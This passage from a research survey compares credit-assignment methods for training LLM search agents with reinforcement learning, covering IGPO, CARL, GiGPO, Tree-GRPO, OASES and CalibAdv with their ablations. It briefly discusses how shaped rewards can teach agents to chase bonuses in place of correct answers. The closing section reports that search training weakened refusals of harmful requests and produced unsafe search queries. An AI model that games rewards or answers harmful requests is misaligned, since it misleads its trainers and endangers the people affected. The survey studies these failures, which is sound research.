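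IGPO's improvement at 3B also calls for some caution, because its 16.6-point lead over GRPO may partly reflect a poor GRPO run. *IG-Search* (2026), which uses information gain to adjust the updates only for the tokens of the search query, reported a smaller gain, though its measures and baselines differ. Its 3B agent averaged 43.0% exact match, 1.6 points above the best trajectory-level method in its comparison and 0.9 above GiGPO, another method that gives individual steps their own credit. IGPO's extra computation is negligible because a single pass scores the answer at every turn, making a training step less than 0.02% slower.

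### CARL: separate credit for searching, extracting and answering

*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) divides an attempt into smaller parts. The agent searches by writing a short Python snippet. The software runs the code and shows the agent the raw results. The agent summarizes what matters, and the software then deletes the raw results, leaving only the summary for later turns.

Each search therefore has an "invoke" segment, which writes the query, and an "assimilate" segment, which extracts the useful information. The attempt ends with a "commit" segment, which gives the answer. At every boundary, the critic estimates *V*, the chance that the attempt will end in a correct answer. The only reward is *R*, the exact-match score of the final answer. The credits are

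credit of an earlier segment = V(after the segment) − V(before it)

credit of the answer = R − V(before the answer)

Suppose the critic estimates the chance of success at 0.2 before a search and 0.6 after the raw results arrive. The agent then extracts a summary that leaves out a useful detail, so the estimate drops to 0.5, but the agent still answers correctly. The search gets 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4, the extraction gets 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and the answer gets 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. The intermediate estimates cancel when the credits are added, so the total is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the difference between the final outcome and the initial estimate.

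The table compares these credits with those from PPO's λ = 1 setting, which also counts every later change.

| Segment | CARL, right answer | CARL, wrong answer | λ = 1, right answer | λ = 1, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Extraction | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Answer | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

With λ at 1 and an all-or-nothing reward, each segment gets positive or zero credit if the attempt succeeds and negative or zero credit if it fails. GRPO gives all three segments the same credit. CARL can give the search positive credit and the extraction negative credit, whatever happens afterwards.

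Kumar and colleagues describe a failed attempt to find out when a film's director was born. The search returned a passage with the director's name and birth year, and received +0.28. The agent's summary kept the name but left out the birth year, and received −0.22.

A search that runs without error can deserve blame too. *TRACE* also gives each turn its own credit. In one of its transcripts, an agent looks for the name Pippa Middleton on a web page and finds it, but in a sentence about the wrong wedding. The agent relies on that sentence and answers wrongly, and the turn gets a credit of −3.63. In another failed attempt in the paper, the six turns get +1.42, −0.10, +0.82, +0.08, −3.41 and −0.97, so most of the blame falls on a mistake in the fifth turn.

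### Training a critic that knows what the model knows

The accuracy of CARL's credits depends on its critic, so Kumar and colleagues train the critic in advance on 32,000 attempts by the untrained model. They first have the model try each question five times without tools, and they class a question as answerable from memory if the model is right at least once. They then collect attempts at both kinds of question, half with tools forbidden and half with tools required. The critic learns to predict the final result from every boundary.

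This warm-up takes about 420 GPU-hours for the 7B model, slightly more than the RL run that follows. Kumar and colleagues gave their Search-R1 PPO baseline the same warm-up, so CARL's advantage over that baseline doesn't come from the warm-up alone.

A check after training covered 261 cases in which a search had returned the answer. The critic's estimate rose in 79% of the cases where the agent's summary kept the answer and fell in 72% of those where the summary lost it. The estimate therefore usually moved in the right direction, but more than a quarter of the summaries that lost the answer were not penalized.

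### CARL's results, and which parts produced them

The agents searched Wikipedia using BM25 keyword search. The table shows exact match (%) on 500 questions per dataset. For multi-word answers, Kumar and colleagues also accepted responses that contained the reference answer. MuSiQue was not in the training data.

| Model and method | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Search-R1 with GRPO | 34.4 | 34.3 | 8.6 | 25.8 |
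| 3B, Search-R1 with PPO | 30.2 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 24.8 |
| 3B, CARL | 40.4 | 44.7 | 21.1 | 35.4 |
| 7B, Search-R1 with GRPO | 39.1 | 36.8 | 18.5 | 31.5 |
| 7B, Search-R1 with PPO | 42.8 | 41.7 | 22.1 | 35.5 |
| 7B, CARL | 47.9 | 48.3 | 30.4 | 42.2 |

CARL beat the best baseline by 9.6 points with a 3B model and by 6.7 with a 7B model. These leads are unlikely to be due to chance, because the CARL and PPO figures are averages over three training runs that differed by less than a point. With Llama 3.1 8B, CARL beat GRPO by 8.3 points.

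Kumar and colleagues point out that these comparisons still don't isolate credit assignment, because CARL also has a different interface and deletes raw search results. Their ablations are more useful because each changes only one part of the 3B system and repeats the training three times. The average covers the three search sets plus GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and FinQA (questions about financial tables).

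| Version at 3B | Average of five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Full CARL | 48.0 |
| Shared credit for search and extraction | 46.0 |
| As many segments, but divided at line breaks | 43.6 |
| As many segments, but divided at random tokens | 42.2 |
| Every later change included in the credit (λ = 1) | 40.9 |
| Critic prepared on randomly chosen attempts | 43.6 |
| No preparation of the critic | 39.8 |

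The λ = 1 version keeps CARL's interface, summaries and prepared critic, but it averaged 26.0% on the three search sets, about the same as the Search-R1 baselines. Without local credit, then, the interface and critic barely improved search results. The pattern was the same at 7B in a single run on HotpotQA, where CARL scored 47.9% with local credit and 42.5% without it, compared with 42.8% for Search-R1 PPO.

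Local credit depended just as much on the critic. Without first preparing the critic, CARL averaged about 25% on the search sets, no better than the λ = 1 version with a good critic. The details of the preparation mattered less. For example, requiring three correct answers out of five before counting a question as answerable from memory left the average unchanged.

Replacing exact match with token F1 raised scores by 1.2 points on HotpotQA and 1.8 on MuSiQue, but lowered them on the arithmetic and financial sets, where an answer with one wrong digit can still share most of its words with the reference.

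The search engine seems to limit this agent more than its training does. Among 100 wrong answers on MuSiQue, 48 came from searches in which BM25 returned nothing useful, 14 from badly written queries and 16 from bad extraction. Giving the trained 7B agent a commercial search engine raised its score from 30.4% to 45.0%, a gain of 14.6 points, compared with CARL's 8.3-point lead over PPO on the same set.

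### Learning when not to search

CARL also taught the agent to search less when it already knew the answer. On about 370 test questions that the untrained 7B model could answer from memory, the CARL agent used a tool 38.6% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the PPO agent. The CARL agent was also right more often on these questions (87.0% against 77.2%). It still used a tool on 97.8% of the remaining questions, so its searching had not declined across the board, as it did for the team of agents in *MultiAgent-OPD*.

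"Could answer from memory" included questions that the untrained model got right only once in five attempts, and some searches on those questions were surely sensible. Kumar and colleagues repeated the count at 3B with stricter definitions. On questions the untrained model had answered correctly all five times, the CARL agent still searched 33.5% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the PPO agent.

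Their explanation is that the critic already gives an easy question a high chance of success, so a search can add little. In one of their examples, the critic estimated the initial chance of success on the same question at 0.32 for the 3B model and 0.71 for the 7B model. A search raised the estimate for the smaller model but not for the larger one, which already knew the answer.

This can't be the whole explanation, because zero credit doesn't discourage a useless but harmless search. The agent learns to skip a search only if searching makes success at least slightly less likely, or if some other part of the method favours short attempts.

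There is some evidence that searching can lower accuracy. Kumar and colleagues forced the trained 7B agent to use a tool on 200 questions it could answer from memory. It got 85.5% right with a working search engine and 79.5% when the engine returned an unrelated passage. BM25 often returns such passages, and a critic that has seen easy questions attempted with and without tools can learn that a search sometimes does harm. The mix of questions used to prepare the critic also affects how much the agent searches. When Kumar and colleagues prepared the 3B critic mostly on easy questions, the average score fell by 1.2 points, and they suggest that the agent then skipped searches it needed.

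With harder questions included, the number of searches fell by much less than 53%. For the 7B model, the average number of tool calls fell from 1.91 to 1.57 on HotpotQA and from 3.48 to 3.28 on MuSiQue, where few questions can be answered from memory.

### When does extra credit leave the best policy unchanged?

Giving an agent bonuses for retrieving a string or displaying a habit can train it to collect those bonuses instead of finding the right answers. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published conditions under which an extra reward can't have this effect. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) restates them for agents whose context grows with every action.

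The method is called potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives every state a number Φ, its potential, which can be any bounded function of what has happened so far. Each step then earns an extra

β × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where β is the discount that the agent's objective already applies to later rewards. The potential must be zero once the attempt is over.

With β = 1 and the estimates from the three-segment example as potentials (0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and finally 0), the extra rewards are +0.4, −0.1 and −0.5, which sum to −0.2. Any other attempt at the same question would get the same total, because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the starting potential, subtracted once. From any later point, the remaining extra rewards also add up to the same amount for every action, so the best action stays the best even if the potentials are badly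 wrong.

Adding the final reward of 1 to the last step gives +0.4, −0.1 and +0.5, which are CARL's credits. But the guarantee doesn't fully apply to CARL, because the potentials change as the critic trains. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it holds only as the critic settles.

The more serious difference is that the guarantee applies to the sum of present and future credits, while CARL gives each segment only its own. Suppose the estimated chance of success starts at 0.2. One query finds a page that looks relevant, and the critic overestimates the chance of success as 0.6 when it is really 0.3, so the query gets +0.4. A different query finds a plain-looking page, for which the critic correctly estimates 0.5, and gets only +0.3. CARL would favour the worse query until the critic became more accurate. With λ at 1, the error would cancel out and the better query would win on average, though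 the credits would be noisier. CARL's sensitivity to such errors is presumably why it gains so much from a well-prepared critic.

Other changes break the guarantee in different ways:

- **Clipping.** *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards an agent's questions for raising its belief in the right answer, but sets negative changes to zero so as not to punish temporary doubt. An agent whose belief falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and then recovers earns 0.3 for going nowhere, and could earn it again.
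- **Normalisation.** IGPO subtracts the average gain from every turn, so the total depends on the number of turns.
- **A potential that never returns to zero.** IGPO's gains stop at the last search, and no later term takes back the value reached there. The agent is therefore rewarded for finishing its search with a high probability on the reference answer, in addition to answering correctly.

An extra reward can still help without the guarantee, but a designer needs experiments to show that it does. The first of these papers tested its signal before training on it, by sampling eight candidate questions at each turn and choosing the one that raised the belief most. The signal was a useful guide. IGPO improved on GRPO despite both of its departures.

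### OASES: testing the evidence by trying to answer

The probability of a fixed string is an indirect measure of whether an agent can answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, use a more direct one. (This is Erhan Zhang's group, not the one behind CaRR.) After every search, they give the model the evidence so far and ask it to answer the question immediately. They score this early answer in the same way as the final one, and reward the search for the improvement:

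reward for search t = α × (score after search t − score before it)

The weight α is normally 0.5. Evidence only helps if the model can use it, so Zhang and colleagues also train the model on the early answers, rewarding each according to its own score. A single model therefore learns both to search and to answer from incomplete evidence.

Like IGPO, OASES leaves the last potential in place, so the search rewards for a whole attempt add up to α times the difference between the scores of the last and first early answers. As a result, a query that leads to fewer correct final answers can earn a higher total reward. Suppose α is 0.5 and one query leads to a correct final answer 60% of the time and a correct last early answer 40% of the time. It earns 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.80 on average, before subtracting the starting score. A query with rates of 55% and 60% earns 0.85. Subtracting α times the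 last early score when the agent answers would restore the right order. Such reversals are probably rare, since the same model writes both answers from the same evidence, but a larger α makes them more likely. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best α was 0.6 for the 7B model and 0.2 for the 14B model.

On five question sets, the 7B agent averaged 50.0% token F1, compared with 45.9% for R1-Searcher, the strongest baseline. The ablations are more informative about the rewards. The table averages F1 over HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue.

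| Version at 7B | Rewards for searches? | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full OASES | Yes | 50.3 |
| Early answers trained, but not used to reward searches | No | 48.4 |
| Neither | No | 48.4 |
| Early answers from the agent, without training them | Yes | 47.5 |
| Early answers from a fixed 7B model | Yes | 47.8 |
| Early answers from GPT-4o | Yes | 48.1 |

(The full system's score on 2Wiki is 59.7 in this experiment and 58.1 in the main results. With the lower figure, its average would be 49.8.)

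Rewarding searches helped only when the model also trained on the early answers. With an untrained evaluator, even GPT-4o, the agents did slightly worse than agents with no reward for searches. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to match the agent's ability as it learns, since a stronger outside model may be able to answer from evidence that the agent can't yet use, or fail to use evidence that the agent can. The differences among these weaker results are small and no repeated runs are reported, so it is safer to say that untrained evaluators didn't help than that they did harm.

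Zhang and colleagues also retested TIPS, an earlier method built on potential-based shaping. Xie et al. (2026) report that TIPS improved exact match by 11.8% over PPO with a 7B model, but in the retest it averaged 38.8% F1, below Search-R1's 42.1%. TIPS measures information gain with a fixed model, which Zhang and colleagues suspect becomes increasingly mismatched with the agent. Potential-based shaping's guarantee about the best possible policy evidently doesn't ensure that a particular training run gets closer to that policy.

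### A general condition for process rewards

Process rewards other than potential-based shaping can also be safe. Wu and colleagues give a condition that applies to any process reward. At every point in an attempt, every action that maximises the total process reward from there on must also maximise the expected final outcome. An agent that is optimal for the process reward is then optimal for the outcome too. If even one of those actions doesn't maximise the expected outcome, an agent can be optimal for the process reward and still give up some correct answers.

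The proof is short because the condition nearly restates the goal, but the result is useful to designers because it shows that the process reward only has to rank the best action first, not match the true chance of success. Wu and colleagues add that the best action still ranks first if every estimated action value is off by less than half the gap between the best action and the next best. If the best query leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and the next best 50%, errors below five percentage points don't change which query ranks first.

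They tested the condition on a task small enough for a computer to find the best policy exactly. An agent has to identify a hidden target using tools with known costs and error rates, then stop and answer. Agents trained on the final outcome behaved most like the optimal planner, while agents rewarded for the immediate progress of each tool call behaved most like a rule that looks only one step ahead. Agents trained on the outcome plus a potential-based reward stayed close to the optimal planner, even when the individual step scores were deliberately disturbed.

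Wu and colleagues then varied how much of the later progress counted towards an earlier action. The agents moved from one-step thinking to planning as this share rose from 50% to 70%. From 95% on, the reward no longer ranked a worse action first in any test situation, and the agents' behaviour barely changed.

Counting later changes made the agent much worse in CARL's ablation, but CARL's estimate measures something different. Wu and colleagues' reward measures how well the agent could answer now, while CARL's critic predicts whether the agent will succeed if it continues. An agent that has just learned that the singer is Britney Spears may still be unable to name her birthplace, but it is much more likely to find it. The critic's estimate can rise as soon as the agent makes that progress. IGPO and OASES measure whether the agent can answer now, so they need to pass later gains back to the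 searches that made them possible.

Wu and colleagues also found the contrast between outcome and one-step rewards when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on plain-language descriptions of the same task. But the model still had exact error rates for each tool and a fixed list of actions. A web-search agent has neither, and nobody can compute its best next query, so a designer can't check the condition directly on a real search task.

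## A controlled comparison of four ways to assign credit

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Yibo Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind E-GRPO) compares four credit rules in practice by training agents with each under the same conditions. Search-R1 gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, based on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer. IGPO also rewards each search for making the reference answer more probable. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO use only final scores, but they compare attempts at the points where those attempts overlap.

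All four agents trained on the same 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue. They used the same code and GRPO objective, with eight attempts per question and at most four search turns per attempt.

### GiGPO: comparing turns that start from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method designed for tasks in which an agent keeps returning to the same place. In one example from a simulated online shop, the agent clicks the second item on a results page, finds it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In another attempt, it clicks "next page" on the same results and never finds the product.

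All three clicks start from the same page, so GiGPO puts them in one group. It scores each click by the reward that followed, discounted for every turn in between. If each turn reduces the reward by 5% and the purchase comes right after the correct click, the correct item scores 0.95, the wrong item 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 and "next page" 0. Normalising these scores as GRPO does gives +0.81, +0.60 and −1.41. GiGPO adds these values to the usual advantage for the whole attempt. The wrong item gets almost as much credit as the right one because the agent recovered from the mistake.

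In the shopping task, a 7B model trained with GiGPO had a success rate of 75.2%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO, averaged over three runs. In a text game about household chores, more than 65% of states occurred more than once, so GiGPO could often compare actions taken from the same state. If no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

States repeat exactly less often in search, because the text before each turn includes everything the agent has read. Zhao and colleagues' version therefore groups states with similar text. But every attempt at a question starts from the same state, so the first query always has a full group, and the discount penalises long searches there. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, four with one search and four with three. Plain GRPO provides no training signal from this group. GiGPO scores the first query 0.95 in the shorter attempts and 0.86 in the longer ones, which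 normalise to +1 and −1, even if all eight queries were identical.

### Tree-GRPO: finishing one attempt in several ways

Tree-GRPO is designed to create the overlap. In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) start with two complete attempts at a question. They pick two random turns in each attempt and have the agent finish it again from each of those turns. This produces two trees of three attempts each. Since a new branch reuses about half of an existing attempt on average, the six attempts take about as much computation as four separate ones.

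Each attempt gets two advantages, one from comparison with the attempts in its own tree and one from comparison with all six attempts. If the rewards in a tree are 1, 1 and 0, the advantages within the tree are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. A turn that all three attempts share gets all three values, which add up to zero, so the comparison within the tree mostly affects the turns after the branches separate. The comparison across trees gives the shared turns credit if their tree did better than the other one.

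With a 3B model, Tree-GRPO averaged 36.8% exact match on four multi-hop datasets, compared with 31.8% for GRPO. Using the trees only to get more attempts, without comparing branches, gave 33.8%, so comparing branches added three points. Comparing branches but not trees made training collapse, because three attempts are too few for a stable average. With a 7B model, the total gain over GRPO was only 1.4 points.

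### Accuracy in five settings

Zhao and colleagues tested their agents four times on each of 4,125 questions from five sets. Some agents called the search tool in a JSON format that the Qwen models had already learned, and others used Search-R1's tags. The table shows average exact match in per cent, and the last row gives the mean of the five settings.

| Model and tool format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
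|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, JSON | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct, JSON | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct, tags | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, tags | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |
| Mean | 44.4 | 44.4 | 38.7 | 42.6 |

The outcome-only method came first in three of the five settings, though in two of them it led by about 15 and 26 questions. Its average score was level with GiGPO's. Using JSON instead of tags changed Search-R1's score on Qwen3-8B by seven points, more than the gap between the best and worst credit rules in either format.

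The ranking also depends on batch size, the number of questions the agent attempts before each update. When Zhao and colleagues raised it from 32 to 64 for the instruct model with tags, Search-R1 rose from 39.6% to 44.9%, and Tree-GRPO fell from first place to last. They report no repeated runs, so some of this change may be due to chance.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The learning rate differed between methods because some collapsed at the standard setting. IGPO's reward for the final answer was token F1, while Search-R1's was exact match. Still, if dividing up the credit added many points on these tasks, the gain should have been clearer.

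IGPO's results varied most, from 49.1% on Qwen3-8B to 29.7% on the base model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a base model is too weak at using what it reads, so the probability it assigns to the reference answer is a poor measure of how useful a search was. The base-model agent searched exactly once per question. It had the highest score of the four on PopQA, where one search is usually enough, but scored only 6.9% on MuSiQue, compared with 25.2% for Search-R1.

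### Did the agents write better queries?

To study individual searches, Zhao and colleagues ran the four Qwen3-8B agents that used JSON on 2,000 new questions with known supporting documents. At every search, they also gave the agent's history to the untrained model, asked it for the next query, and compared what the two queries retrieved. Recall is the share of the supporting documents that a search found, and overlap is the share of its results that the agent had already seen. All rows except the second are percentages.

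| | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 64.0 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 59.5 |
| Search turns per question | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| Recall, trained agent | 37.2 | 49.6 | 43.1 | 39.8 |
| Recall, untrained model | 41.7 | 40.0 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Overlap, trained agent | 4.2 | 10.5 | 40.2 | 26.5 |
| Overlap, untrained model | 7.9 | 7.6 | 36.0 | 8.7 |

Three of the four agents found fewer of the needed documents per search than the untrained model would have found from the same position. The difference was negligible for IGPO but 4.5 points for Search-R1. GiGPO's agent did almost ten points better than the untrained model. Its answers were no more accurate than Search-R1's, so its higher recall mainly reduced the number of turns it needed.

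A good search can have low recall. A good first query for the perfume question finds the page on Curious but cannot find the page on Britney Spears's birthplace, so it retrieves at most half of the evidence. An agent that searches for one fact at a time will score lower on recall per search than one that searches for everything at once.

In the JSON format, one tool call could contain a list of queries, and the agent could choose how many documents to receive. Zhao and colleagues count turns, not queries. GiGPO's agent had an incentive to finish in few turns, and it could have raised its recall by sending more queries or requesting more documents per call, without writing better queries.

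### How the credit rules shape search habits

The low number of searches by agents trained with GiGPO is the easiest result to trace to a method's credit rule, because GiGPO's discount favours short attempts. Zhao and colleagues trained agents with all four methods at five batch sizes in two of the settings, and the GiGPO agents made the fewest searches in nine of those ten comparisons.

They attribute IGPO's long searches to its reward for every turn. When the answers are wrong, the final reward is close to zero, so the gains from single searches dominate the update and the agent learns to keep searching. But IGPO subtracts the average gain, so an extra search is rewarded only if it is more informative than average. The number of searches also varied with the batch size and the model. When the batch size was doubled, the same model trained with IGPO made 1.47 searches per question instead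 of 2.99. The base model trained with IGPO made one search per question.

Most of IGPO's overlap probably comes from searching after the useful documents have run out. Given the same histories, 36% of the documents retrieved by the untrained model would also have been old. But Tree-GRPO's queries retrieved three times as much old material as the untrained model's. Zhao and colleagues describe Tree-GRPO as intermediate because comparing branches neither penalises extra turns nor rewards each one. That may explain how many searches its agent makes, but not why they retrieve so many old documents.

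Search-R1's agent repeated itself least, although its reward does not measure repetition. The agent has only four search turns, and a search that returns documents it has already retrieved wastes one of them, so attempts that avoid such searches should succeed more often. The outcome reward can therefore teach the agent to avoid repetition without assigning credit to individual turns.

Agents trained and tested with a limit of 32 turns scored about four to six points lower than those with a limit of four, except for Tree-GRPO's, which stayed near 44%. At the higher limit, Search-R1's agent averaged 5.4 searches and GiGPO's 1.4. Zhao and colleagues note that these questions can almost always be answered within eight searches. Their agents also searched a fixed local collection, because running about 100 experiments on the live web would have cost too much. An attempt with two searches has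 very few steps to divide credit among. The results are therefore weak evidence about web tasks like Kimi-Researcher's, where one score covers more than twenty steps.

### Training questions without evidence

Zhao and colleagues also found that 295,331 of the supporting documents listed for HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue were missing from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Search-R1 and many later systems use. Of the 9,000 training questions, 3,321 lacked some of their evidence.

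A group of eight wrong answers produces no learning signal in GRPO, so these questions could do harm only if the agent sometimes answered them correctly. Search-R1's agent answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once, including 831 that it answered correctly in all eight attempts. The remaining 866 groups mixed right and wrong answers, so almost 10% of the training questions produced updates that may have rewarded memory or luck. The other methods had between 698 and 890 mixed groups.

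Some of these answers may have come from other passages that contained the fact. Others are easy to guess. A typical 2Wiki question asks which film had the director who died later, *Il Coraggio* or *Shark Monroe*. An agent that picks a film at random will get both right and wrong answers in over 99% of groups of eight attempts. Its searches in the lucky attempts then get credit, whether or not they were useful.

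Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and trained the Qwen3-8B agents again. The table gives average exact match (%).

| Method | Original corpus throughout | Corrected for testing only | Corrected for training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 36.2 | 43.7 | 49.5 |
| GiGPO | 36.9 | 44.1 | 47.2 |
| IGPO | 36.4 | 43.7 | 49.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 35.8 | 42.6 | 44.6 |

Correcting the corpus throughout added between 9 and 13 points, while the best and worst methods were never more than five points apart. About seven points came simply from testing agents on a corpus that contained the evidence. Training on the corrected corpus added another two to six, which is comparable to the gap between methods. (The claim that the corpus matters more than the method holds for this model. On the Qwen2.5 base model, IGPO and Search-R1 were almost 16 points apart.)

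With the original corpus, the four methods scored within 1.1 points of each other, and Search-R1 came third. A researcher using that corpus could easily have concluded that the credit rule made no difference, or that process credit worked slightly better.

Deleting the faulty questions also helped. With every method, agents trained on only the 5,679 answerable questions scored at least 1.4 points higher than agents trained on all 9,000 with the original corpus. When agents trained on only the answerable questions, the choice of training corpus made little difference to their scores.

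### ReasonRAG: the case for process supervision

An earlier comparison, *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (Wenlin Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, presented at NeurIPS), reached the opposite conclusion. It trained a 7B agent, ReasonRAG, on scored steps. ReasonRAG averaged 34.4% exact match on five question sets, against 32.8% for Search-R1, and used about 5,000 training questions instead of 90,000.

ReasonRAG trains its agent on a fixed set of examples generated by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, rather than on the agent's own attempts. GPT-4o first explored the questions by building trees of partial attempts. The value of a step is the average correctness of the attempts that pass through it, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with the number of steps. Like GiGPO's discount, this factor favours short searches. Zhang and colleagues then trained the agent on 13,289 pairs of alternative next steps,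 one better than the other, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one.

The comparison with Search-R1 therefore changes nearly everything at once:

- **Data.** ReasonRAG's pairs came from GPT-4o and covered questions from three of the five test sets. Search-R1 had trained on only one of those sets.
- **Algorithm.** ReasonRAG used DPO on stored pairs. The Search-R1 agent was a released model trained with PPO on its own attempts.
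- **Budget.** The figure of 5,000 questions leaves out the cost of exploration. GPT-4o built trees for 9,000 questions, of which 4,603 yielded usable pairs.
- **Search.** Zhang and colleagues used a different retriever from the one Search-R1 had trained with, and they had added documents from three of the question sets to the 2018 Wikipedia.

Their own control experiment is more informative. They trained ReasonRAG's workflow with an outcome reward, following Search-R1's recipe. With 5,000 questions it averaged 21.3%, slightly worse than the untrained agent's 22.0%. With 10,000 it reached 32.0%, compared with 34.5% for process supervision. Doubling the data added almost eleven points, so the outcome-reward agent would probably have kept improving with more. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the data efficiency of process supervision than for a better final agent.

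When Zhang and colleagues trained the agent to imitate the preferred steps without using the rejected ones, it averaged only 23.9%. Copying GPT-4o therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage, and the contrast between good and bad steps seems to have been important.

The step scores can be unfair to a good start. A judge model that was given the reference answer scored unfinished attempts, which saved the time of running them to the end. In one printed example, an attempt at the film question has found the director of *Il Coraggio*, and the judge gives it 15 out of 100 because it is incomplete. Another attempt opens with the same query and evidence, then looks up the rest, and gets 88. The scores differ because the judge was grading how much the agent had finished rather than how likely it was to succeed.

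Zhao and colleagues did not test ReasonRAG, and they chose two of their process methods partly because those need no stronger model. Their results don't rule out that expert-made comparisons of steps are useful, particularly when training questions are scarce. The later *ProRAG* (2026) also starts from tree search, but uses it to train a model that scores steps and supplies rewards during RL. It likewise includes an initial phase of imitation.

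### When the optimiser breaks the agent

A low score for the outcome reward can also mean that training collapsed before the agent had learned what it could from the reward. Search-R1's GRPO runs are prone to this. Deng and colleagues traced the problem to right and wrong attempts that begin with the same search. To test this, they took questions with both kinds of attempt, applied a single GRPO update for each question and measured the probability of the right attempts before and after. The update was supposed to raise that probability, but late in training, just before the collapse, the probability fell for more than half of the questions.

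Without the extra term that Deng and colleagues use to protect successful attempts, training collapsed within 300 steps for all four of their 3B and 7B models. Attempt length and search frequency were not increasing at this stage, so they do not explain the collapse.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, compared several ways to assign credit. Jiayi Wu also worked on Zhao and colleagues' study. They trained models with each method on the same HotpotQA and 2Wiki questions, using the same search engine. The table shows some of the results for a 7B base model, measured by average token F1 over seven test sets. For runs that collapsed, the score comes from the last checkpoint saved before the collapse.

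| Method | Separate credit for turns? | Average F1 (%) | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 with GRPO | No | 49.2 | Step 58 of 205 |
| The same, with Deng and colleagues' term | No | 54.7 | None |
| GiGPO | Yes | 47.8 | None |
| Tree-GRPO | Yes | 52.5 | Step 147 of 205 |
| CalibAdv | Yes | 56.7 | None |

Tree-GRPO scored more than three points higher than Search-R1, but this lead may not show an advantage for turn-level credit. Tree-GRPO's agent trained for 89 more steps before collapsing, and the outcome-only agent overtook it once the outcome-only training was stable. Zhao and colleagues, who adjusted the learning rates to prevent collapse, found Search-R1 ahead of Tree-GRPO in three of five settings. So some of the weakness blamed on the outcome reward seems to come from GRPO. GiGPO avoided collapse, but its agent averaged only 1.28 searches, which left few turns where something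 could go wrong.

CalibAdv, Wu and colleagues' own method, suggests that separate credit for turns still has some value after training is stable. For each search in a wrong attempt, it reduces the penalty by the share of retrieved documents that also appeared in a correct attempt at the same question. In the wrong attempt that answered the perfume question with just "McComb", GRPO gave both good searches −0.58. CalibAdv would change both to 0 if a correct attempt had retrieved all the same passages.

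By this measure, about 44% of the penalised searches were probably good, because a correct attempt had also found every document they returned. The measure is rough but reasonable. In a sample of searches, a judge model rated 83% of those with full overlap as helpful, compared with 17% of those with no overlap.

The ablations separate the gain from fixing the optimiser from the gain from assigning credit to turns. Wu and colleagues found that GRPO sends conflicting signals to the marker that opens each block of reasoning, since right and wrong attempts all contain it. They had the software write the marker so that the update ignored it, which raised the average from 49.2% to 52.6% and let training finish. Reducing the penalties for good searches raised it to 56.3%, and rebalancing the positive and negative credit for final answers raised it to 56.7%. But when they halved every penalty for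 a search, good or bad, the agent reached 55.1%. Telling good searches from bad ones therefore added about 1.6 points, and much of the rest of the gain came from penalising searches less.

Those 1.6 points come from training on the uncorrected 2018 Wikipedia. When an agent answers from memory because the evidence is missing, CalibAdv treats the pages it retrieved as good documents and protects other attempts that retrieved the same irrelevant pages from being penalized. The method might do better on a corpus that contains the evidence.

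## SafeSearch: what an answer-only reward does to refusals

All the methods compared so far are designed for questions the agent should answer. Users also ask for help with fraud, stalking or violence, and instruct models learn to refuse such requests before they learn to search. The answer reward has no term for appropriate refusals, and any refusal scores 0. The training data contains no harmful requests, so any change in how the agent handles them is a side effect.

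### Refusals before and after search training

Yang, Padarha and colleagues looked for this side effect in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search is Unsafe* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 3B with PPO on Search-R1's two question sets, rewarding exact-match answers and correct format. They then gave the agents 299 one-sentence harmful requests from four public benchmarks. A judge model scored each response on how firmly it refused and how harmless it was, and scored each search query separately. The table shows the scores with local Wikipedia search, on a scale where 100 is safest.

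| Model | Qwen, refusal | Qwen, answer | Qwen, queries | Llama, refusal | Llama, answer | Llama, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, before search RL | 91.8 | 92.5 | – | 96.2 | 96.9 | – |
| Instruct, after search RL | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 | 97.1 | 96.2 | 41.3 |
| Base, after search RL | 38.5 | 42.7 | 10.7 | 31.0 | 39.9 | 4.8 |

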